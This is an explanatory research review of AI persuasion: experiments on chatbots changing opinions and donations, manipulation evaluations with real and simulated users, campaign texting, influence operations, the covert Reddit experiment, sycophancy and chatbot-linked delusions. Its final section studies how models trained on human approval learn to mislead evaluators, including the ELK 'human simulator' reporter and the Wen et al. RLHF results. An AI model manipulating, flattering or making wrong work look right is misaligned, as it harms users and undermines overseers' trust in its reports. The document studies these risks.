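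Many participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. Some of the persuasion measured in these experiments may therefore come from misinforming people, even if the system was not instructed to deceive them.

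In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, though this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

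The donations show that the AI could affect behaviour as well as stated opinions. But participants were giving away part of a pound they had just received. The canvassers' firm had raised about £36 per donor in its earlier campaigns for the charity, and people may be much harder to persuade when they have to give that much of their own money.

Most of the influence also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

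The human persuaders had some handicaps, as they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, and they were strangers to the participants. A letter from a person's own doctor might move them more than a letter from any stranger. Effects outside the laboratory will also depend on whether people choose to have such conversations.

### Information and personal data

In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems received no profile of the person they were talking to, so the results don't show how much a profile would have helped. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

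The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the participant agreed with a proposal and why. The second was to train models on successful conversations, about half of which came with these opinions and nine other details about the participant, including age, education and party. The third was to use a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The chatbot wrote at least 12 candidates for each reply, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. Some of these predictions used the personal data and others did not.

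Across all three methods, personal data increased the effect on opinions by an average of 0.43 points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. Sorting people perfectly into two equal groups would produce the same 0.43-point gain if the right message moved them only 0.86 points more than the wrong one.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that attend more closely to the participant did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive: connecting the argument to the participant's moral values, and drawing out the participant's views at length before arguing.

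Modelling people may still help with persuasion. The reward model is a model of people, because it predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. Using it to choose the replies of two open Llama models increased their persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different instructions to the models, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This calculation is rough, since the effect of a claim may differ between the two comparisons, but it suggests that choosing replies with the reward model added something persuasive besides more claims.

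For the leading commercial models, the gain from the reward model was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to make much difference. A better reward model, or more varied replies to choose from, might therefore produce a larger gain.

A chatbot without a profile can also adapt to what people write, for instance by talking about pensions after the widower mentions his. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which is less than the full effect of modelling the person. In the same experiments, conversations with two GPT models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Adapting to the participant may explain part of this, but the conversations also contained much more information. To separate these effects, researchers could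 compare a conversation with a text of the same length that makes the same claims to everyone.

The reliance on information reduced accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But lying does not seem to have made it more persuasive. In another test, telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

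### Why other studies found larger effects of personal data

Earlier research had suggested that personal data was more useful for persuasion. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages matched to the recipient's psychological profile. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised messages.

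*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result for conversations. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participants. When GPT-4 had this data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it. When these two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4 percent of the time.

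In this comparison, GPT-4 both replaces the human and receives personal data, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.3 percent compared with human opponents, but this difference was not statistically significant.

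The published article described that difference as significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal data raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase. The experiment therefore suggests that personal data helped GPT-4, but it can't rule out that the data made no difference.

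After this correction, the two results are compatible. If people's ratings in the British experiments had a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points would raise the odds of higher agreement by roughly 3 to 5 percent, which is within the range in the GPT-4 debates but near the bottom. Small experiments tend to attract attention when chance inflates their effects, so the much bigger British study is probably a better guide to the typical effect size.

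Some of the difference may still be real. The models in the British study had more personal data than those in the GPT-4 debates, so a lack of data can't explain the smaller effect. Many of the British conversations were already full of facts, and a profile may add less to a strong argument than to a weak one. Participants could also explain their views over up to ten turns, so the models could learn about them without a profile. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (*Scaling language model size*) had suggested that a profile might help more in a conversation than in a single message, but the British experiments give that idea little support.

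None of these experiments provides much evidence about the effect of exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Knowing someone's age and political party may help only slightly in an argument about transport policy, but a fraudster could benefit greatly from knowing that a widower dreads debt. It would be hard to measure the size of that benefit without harming people.

### Manipulation about policy, money and health

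In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants had to form an opinion on a public policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or choose between two food supplements. Google DeepMind also uses the method to help decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold.

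About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, which was told not to deceive them or make up information. The rest read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The researchers measured how often the model attempted manipulation (propensity) separately from how often people's beliefs or behaviour changed (efficacy).

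To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, another language model checked its replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when Gemini was given only a goal and no such instruction.

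The table covers participants who began on the opposite side from the one the model or the cards promoted. It shows the percentage who switched sides, calculated from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Finance | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Health | 55 | 41 | 46 |

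On policy issues, the version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other version but changed hardly any more minds. The difference of about 3 points could easily be chance, though the true difference could be as large as 9 points. Both versions did much better than the cards.

Ordinary arguments probably explain much of this. Both versions of the model could answer questions and give reasons, and the measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, whether it came from a good reason or a manipulative tactic. If most people who changed their minds did so because of the reasons, adding appeals to fear would make little difference to the total.

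Some cues may also have offset others. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Conversations in which it blamed another group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were associated with more change in beliefs. These correlations do not show what the cues caused, because the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when somebody was already resisting.

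Miscounting the cues would also make them look less related to the outcome. The model that looked for them was right on 95 percent of clear examples, but matched people's judgements on only 57 percent of harder ones. Human experts and non-experts also often disagreed about what counts as manipulation.

On health, instructions to manipulate clearly raised the percentage of participants who switched, from 41 to 55. Akbulut and colleagues did not count manipulative cues in those conversations, so it is uncertain whether manipulative tactics caused the increase. Participants also found the model that was told to manipulate more knowledgeable and helpful than the model that was given only a goal. The goal-only model seemed repetitive, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health, so fewer participants may have switched simply because it conversed poorly.

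The cards make it harder to compare results across topics. The health cards took the form of reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made any advantage for the AI look smaller. The finance cards were much less effective than the conversations, but the AI may have done well there partly because it could explain how the funds worked.

The researchers also offered participants a chance to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where 62 percent of participants who had talked to the model instructed to manipulate them put bonus money into their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards. However, people invested in whichever strategy they had chosen, even if they had ignored the model's advice, so the conversation may have made them more confident rather than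 led them to follow its advice. The AI had no statistically significant effect on policy-related donations or spending on supplements.

Results in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the US and the UK were often similar. For instance, Indian participants were more willing to commit money or take other action on policy and health, although fewer became more convinced of their initial view. These comparisons pool the conditions and don't subtract the effect of the cards, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, but not how the AI's influence differed between countries. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from the UK will hold in India.

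*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared manipulative chatbots with a neutral one in an experiment where 233 participants faced imaginary financial and emotional decisions. Those who talked to a manipulative chatbot were significantly more likely to move towards harmful options and away from the best ones. Because the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, conversation with a chatbot alone can't explain the difference. But only the manipulative chatbots promoted a harmful option, so the experiment does not show whether honest arguments for the same option would have worked just as well. People may also accept bad advice more readily when their decisions have no real consequences.

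The amount of harm depends on both how often a model attempts manipulation (propensity) and how often those attempts succeed (efficacy). A model that attempts manipulation in 30 of 100 conversations and succeeds in one harms fewer people than a model that attempts it in five and succeeds in two. Counting only attempts would make the first model look more harmful. But a failed attempt is still a reason to distrust a model, and it might have succeeded with somebody else.

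### Tests with simulated victims

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically let a chatbot try to make a lonely person dependent on it. Many tests therefore use another language model as the target. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger ones, tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios ranging from shopping advice to emotional support.

In each scenario, GPT-4o plays a user with a particular personality and psychological weaknesses, and talks to the tested model for four turns. The tested model has an objective hidden from the user. It writes private reasoning and a reply, and the simulated user sees only the reply. GPT-4o then reads both the reasoning and the replies, and scores 15 manipulative strategies, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10.

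Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each had an average total above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite having similar general abilities, so a capable model does not have to be manipulative. Flattery was among the most common strategies, but no model flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations.

Such a test can reveal quite a lot about propensity. Researchers test every model with the same kinds of user and the same objectives, so large differences in score probably reflect differences in how the models behave. They can also change a model's instructions and repeat the test. Yue and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that its tactics were highly sensitive to both harmful and benign instructions.

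But even a model's propensity to manipulate depends on how its target behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent when it was not. The simulation preserved the order of the two conditions but more than doubled both rates.

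Simulated victims are much less useful for measuring efficacy, because the victim is a model of a person. When GPT-4o plays somebody with low self-esteem who gives in to pressure, its replies are predictions of what such a person would write. The simulated victim has no money at stake and can't ask family for advice. If these predictions are wrong, the measured effect will be wrong too. As the comparisons with survey experiments showed, no single correction factor would fix such errors.

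CogManip scores how well the simulated user resists manipulation, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score. This correlation may not show that manipulation works, because GPT-4o played every victim and judged every conversation. It may write vulnerable victims who give in to manipulation more readily than real people would, and it may give lower resistance scores in conversations it rates as manipulative.

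Simulated people may react differently from real people to emotional pressure. In CogManip, emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly associated with low resistance (−0.81). In the DeepMind experiment, real people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear. The two studies define their categories differently, and neither assigned the tactics at random, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they could mean that the victims simulated by GPT-4o give in to emotional pressure that would annoy a real person.

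Researchers could check this by running some of the less risky scenarios, such as those about shopping, with both people and simulated users. If the same models and tactics were most effective in both versions, simulations would be a reasonable way to decide what to test on people next. Until then, training a model to score well on such a test could be risky, because it might remove the tactics that work on GPT-4o's simulation of a vulnerable person but leave those that work on real people such as the widower.

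## Evidence from AI systems in use

Persuasion experiments begin with somebody who has agreed to take part. Outside the laboratory, an AI system first has to get people to pay attention, so its average influence is roughly a product:

average effect = share of people who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose the dry town's council uses a chatbot to text 10,000 residents about the water charge. If one in fifty replies, and each conversation makes a resident 10 percentage points more likely to support the charge, the council gains 20 supporters. In an experiment where all 10,000 took part, equally persuasive conversations would produce 1,000 new supporters.

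### Advertising and text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the November 2026 elections, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans.

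The Wesleyan Media Project put the total at $19.7 million in May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and just under $80 million in early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Both figures are minimums, because the group finds these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for artificial-looking images, and so misses AI images that nobody notices. Only 27 percent of the ads it had found by 11 October carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

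*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) describes the $187 million as more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024. Spending rose a lot, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the Wesleyan group began regularly counting AI ads only in May 2026 and may have missed more of them in 2024 than in 2026.

The $187 million was spent on promoting the ads, and the figure doesn't show how many people watched them or changed their minds. It is also poor evidence of how well AI models people. One ad that NHPR describes put four left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse. AI made the pictures, but every viewer saw the same film, and making it required no knowledge of any particular voter.

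Text messages come closer to the laboratory experiments, because the AI system holds a conversation. The essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of voters responded to a chatbot and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed for an hour or more. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* attributes the first figure to the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, but the second is a general statement by Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells such chatbots. Earlier, in July 2026, KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying* reported his claim that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, which need not take an hour.

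The rate of conversation calculated from the firm's own totals is lower, perhaps because many replies don't lead to a conversation or because people receive several texts. Wisconsin Public Radio reports a similar rate for a group that supported a Wisconsin Supreme Court candidate.

| Sender | Texts sent or people texted | Conversations or replies | Rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7 |
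| Vector Political, by July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Vector Political, later in the campaign | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | about 1.2 |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9 |

CBS News also describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. If Parsi's chatbot had moved its 400 partners that far, the average shift per text sent would have been 0.07 points. AI persuasion may still be good value. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly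 give it a new kind of power.

Campaigns also use these systems to learn about voters. A supplier called Convos gives each person who replies a score from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to campaign for them). Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns use simulated people to forecast opinion. Neither report includes an independent test of accuracy.

### What election results can reveal

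Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they did most of the AI advertising. But the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) gives the same average for 27 races for governor and senator.

The difference between polls and results has many causes:

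result − polls = late persuasion + errors about who will vote + errors about who answers polls + other late events

If AI ads had won the Republicans half a point in the last weeks while everything else pushed the result 4.5 points towards the Democrats, the polls would still have underestimated the Democrats by four points. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of the error to pollsters' models of who would vote, but Pew considers it far too early to identify the causes.

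The comparison also misses any persuasion that happened before the final polls, because those polls would already reflect it. By early September, campaigns had spent nearly $80 million on AI ads.

The results count against a huge late effect. If AI ads had moved voters ten points towards the Republicans in the final weeks, other errors would have had to total 14 points in the opposite direction. But nobody should have expected advertising to have such an effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people choose in American general elections. Political messages, whether or not AI produces them, therefore normally have effects too small to see in election results.

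An experiment would be much more informative, and texting firms could run one. If a conversation changes four votes in a hundred but fewer than 2 percent of the people texted have one, a firm that texted a random half of its voters would need about 16 million voters to detect the effect. It could instead wait until people reply, then randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that discusses an unrelated topic. With about 4,900 people, a seventh of the number of conversations Vector Political had, the firm would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if all of them later said how they had voted.

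### Covert influence operations

A covert influence operation uses fake accounts or websites to spread a message while hiding who is behind it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used its models. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts stayed within one community on one platform) to 6 (posts led to a policy response or a call for violence). Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

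In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found little sign that the campaign reached a real audience.

These reports are good evidence that AI doesn't guarantee an audience, but they probably underestimate what such operations can achieve. Investigators find clumsy operations more easily than skilful ones, and a developer can't see what people do with other companies' models. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that misuse of its products had little effect.

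A propaganda operation can also benefit from AI without becoming more persuasive. In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked website that had begun using OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A score for the reach of a single campaign would not measure this gain in productivity.

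### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there.

For some comments, a language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their previous posts, and the system tailored its argument to this profile. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought).

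The researchers' draft reported deltas for about 18 percent of the personalised comments and 17 percent of those written without a profile, several times the human rate. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The inferred profiles seem to have added very little, which is consistent with the small gain from personal data in the British experiments.

Success on this forum doesn't show that the accounts could have persuaded people elsewhere. Its users ask for counterarguments and promise to read them, so the researchers' choice of forum gave the accounts an attentive audience. The comparison with people also wasn't randomised, and it included some who commented only in passing, whereas the system wrote a full argument every time.

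The forum's moderators objected when they learned of the experiment in 2025. Nobody had consented to take part, the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and some users had discussed painful subjects with an AI posing as a person. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. They replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that one of them had checked every comment before posting it. The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The results have therefore never passed peer review, and other scientists can't check them against the data.

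### Dependence, flattery and delusions

Most people ignore a chatbot's text, but a few give it a lot of attention. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes with his firm's chatbot, described coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone before. A 14-minute experiment can't show the effects of talking to a system this way every evening for a year.

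In one of the few longer experiments, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The researchers randomised only the topics and whether people typed or spoke, and these had smaller, mixed effects.

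The causal evidence is better for sycophancy, the tendency of a system to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of good advice. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss a personal conflict with a flattering or a less flattering model. Participants who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

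Training models on users' approval risks producing more flattery, as Williams and colleagues' simulations suggested. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too agreeable. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Flattery could be most dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality. In 2025, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 17 reported cases, many from the news, of people developing delusions while using chatbots heavily. Some believed they had a spiritual mission or that the chatbot was a god. These cases show that a chatbot can take part in a delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. Morrin and colleagues returned to these delusions in *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026).

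A case that Joseph Pierre and colleagues published in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of psychosis. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital with medication. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively.

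Some users would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. About 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so we should expect more than 200,000 new cases a year among 800 million users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 out of 800 million. This estimate doesn't measure how many of those people the chatbot harmed.

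Heavy use may also be an early symptom. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Researchers could use dated chat histories to check whether heavy use began before or after the first signs of illness. They could also study a sudden change to a model, such as the GPT-4o update, because it reaches healthy and ill users at the same time. If delusional conversations became more common during the update and then less common again, changes in users' prior health would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

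If a chatbot turns someone's passing suspicion into a firm belief that puts them in hospital, it has caused harm, even if the person was already vulnerable and most people would have dismissed the same reply.

### Why persuasive systems may have little power

Tadepalli thinks persuasion experiments are unrealistically easy for AI systems, because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the system as a trusted source. Simon also thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them once they are listening. Linch is more cautious but similarly gives the experiments less weight than the limited visible impact of current systems. Linch places these systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, counting relationship-building and mass persuasion as well as arguments.

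One reply is that much of the influence is hidden. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to stop a Republican from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. No campaign had paid for this advice, so no count of advertising includes it, and the voter was already attentive and trusting when she asked. Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has seen a bot account change somebody's mind, but people can judge only the accounts they recognise as bots. Users of r/ChangeMyView apparently went months without recognising the Zurich bots.

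Effects may also take time to appear. The British experiments are evidence against this for single conversations, because most of the influence faded within months. But Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than either study measured.

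Finally, experiments may fail to bring out everything a system can do. Linch notes that GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate its arguments, but at the 98th on the real Reddit forum. This is weak support, since the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the forum's users reported whether they had changed their minds. The Reddit accounts could also give false identities, a tactic OpenAI's test did not measure.

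If attention is the main obstacle, a more persuasive model will hardly make unsolicited texts more effective, because about 98 percent of people will still not reply. Those who do reply should be about as easy to influence as participants in an experiment. If distrust is the main obstacle, even those who reply should change their minds less than participants in an experiment do. People who think the effects are hidden expect controlled trials to find influence that can't be seen in election results, and they expect that influence to grow as more people ask chatbots for advice.

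Both sides should expect the most influence where people already seek out a system and trust it. Researchers could measure this influence by randomly varying how such an assistant answers political questions for users who have agreed to take part, then surveying their opinions for a year. If opinions still didn't differ between the groups at the end, that would be much stronger evidence for Tadepalli's view than the Republicans' defeat in the midterms.

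## What accurate models of people mean for human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI means that people check, correct and approve an AI system's work, and it depends on their noticing mistakes. Suppose the dry town's treasurer has a system draft the budget for the water charge, and the draft counts a government grant twice. If the system has an accurate enough model of her, it can predict which mistakes she will miss.

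### From approval to reliability

The argument for concern starts with the fact that people judge AI systems' work. Developers pay people to rate answers, users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and a treasurer approves an AI-drafted budget or sends it back.

The second premise is that training rewards what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the system more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

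The third premise is that a system that predicts people's judgement well can earn approval even when its work is wrong. This can happen only when people misjudge the quality of the work. If the treasurer had time to trace every figure, she would approve only correct budgets. But people often can't check everything, and many participants in the persuasion experiments could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

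It follows that a better model of the judges can make their approval less informative. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and the checkers approve all 70. They also approve 10 of the 30 wrong ones. An approved answer is then right about 88 percent of the time:

share of approved answers that are right = 70 ÷ (70 + 10) = 0.875

If the system learns to win approval for 20 of the wrong answers, the share of approved answers that are correct falls to 70 ÷ (70 + 20), or 78 percent. The system is no better at its job, but its approval rate has risen from 80 to 90 percent. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the system had improved.

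This calculation assumes that the number of right answers stays the same. A system that gets better at predicting people may well also get better at budgets. If the checkers keep approving two thirds of the wrong answers, the system would have to get about 82 answers in 100 right for an approved answer to be as reliable as before. The argument therefore depends on whether the system's work improves faster than its ability to make mistakes look right.

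A system can also win undeserved approval by trial and error, without understanding anybody, just as the payment reminders were chosen. A good model of people would help it most with a new checker or an unfamiliar kind of work, where it has no past approvals to learn from.

### Reporting what the checker would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan. The system carries out plans whose forecast videos look good to human judges. But a plan could lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal when the real diamond is gone. The predictor may well represent the diamond's absence, because it has to model why the camera will show a diamond.

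An obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The trainers can use only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If the video is misleading, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

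The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so they fit correctly labelled training data equally well. When people make mistakes, the human simulator fits better. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong. The direct translator agrees with 990 of the labels, while a human simulator that predicts people perfectly agrees with all 1,000. The more accurately the human simulator models people, the better this dishonest reporter fits the data.

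Asking an AI system whether it is honest would not help if it always gives the answer the questioner is most likely to believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical chatbot that does this. When the questioner asks whether it is completely honest, it says yes. When he asks for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on the people he already dislikes, and he is delighted.

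The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one of the proposals for favouring the direct translator, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward without being any more honest, by picking at random among the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, and do not estimate how often it would fail. They also think it plausible that a reporter would most naturally answer by translating what the predictor already represents. Their example shows that honest answers in easy cases don't guarantee honest answers in hard ones, but it doesn't show how today's systems behave.

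### Evaluators misled after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the argument on real evaluators. They trained two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. People then judged each model's work from before and after RLHF. The 35 evaluators who judged the answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

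After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the number of correct answers barely increased. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that people approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
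| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the study but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning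 to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

The critics then gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason in writing before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result was therefore fragile and may have depended on the older model or the way it answered, as well as on the missing text.

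The original researchers reply to the critique in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators often have no time to read long articles. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

The critics tested only one of the three settings in the table and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on programs. The human results are therefore still some evidence that training can make a model's mistakes harder to spot, though poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

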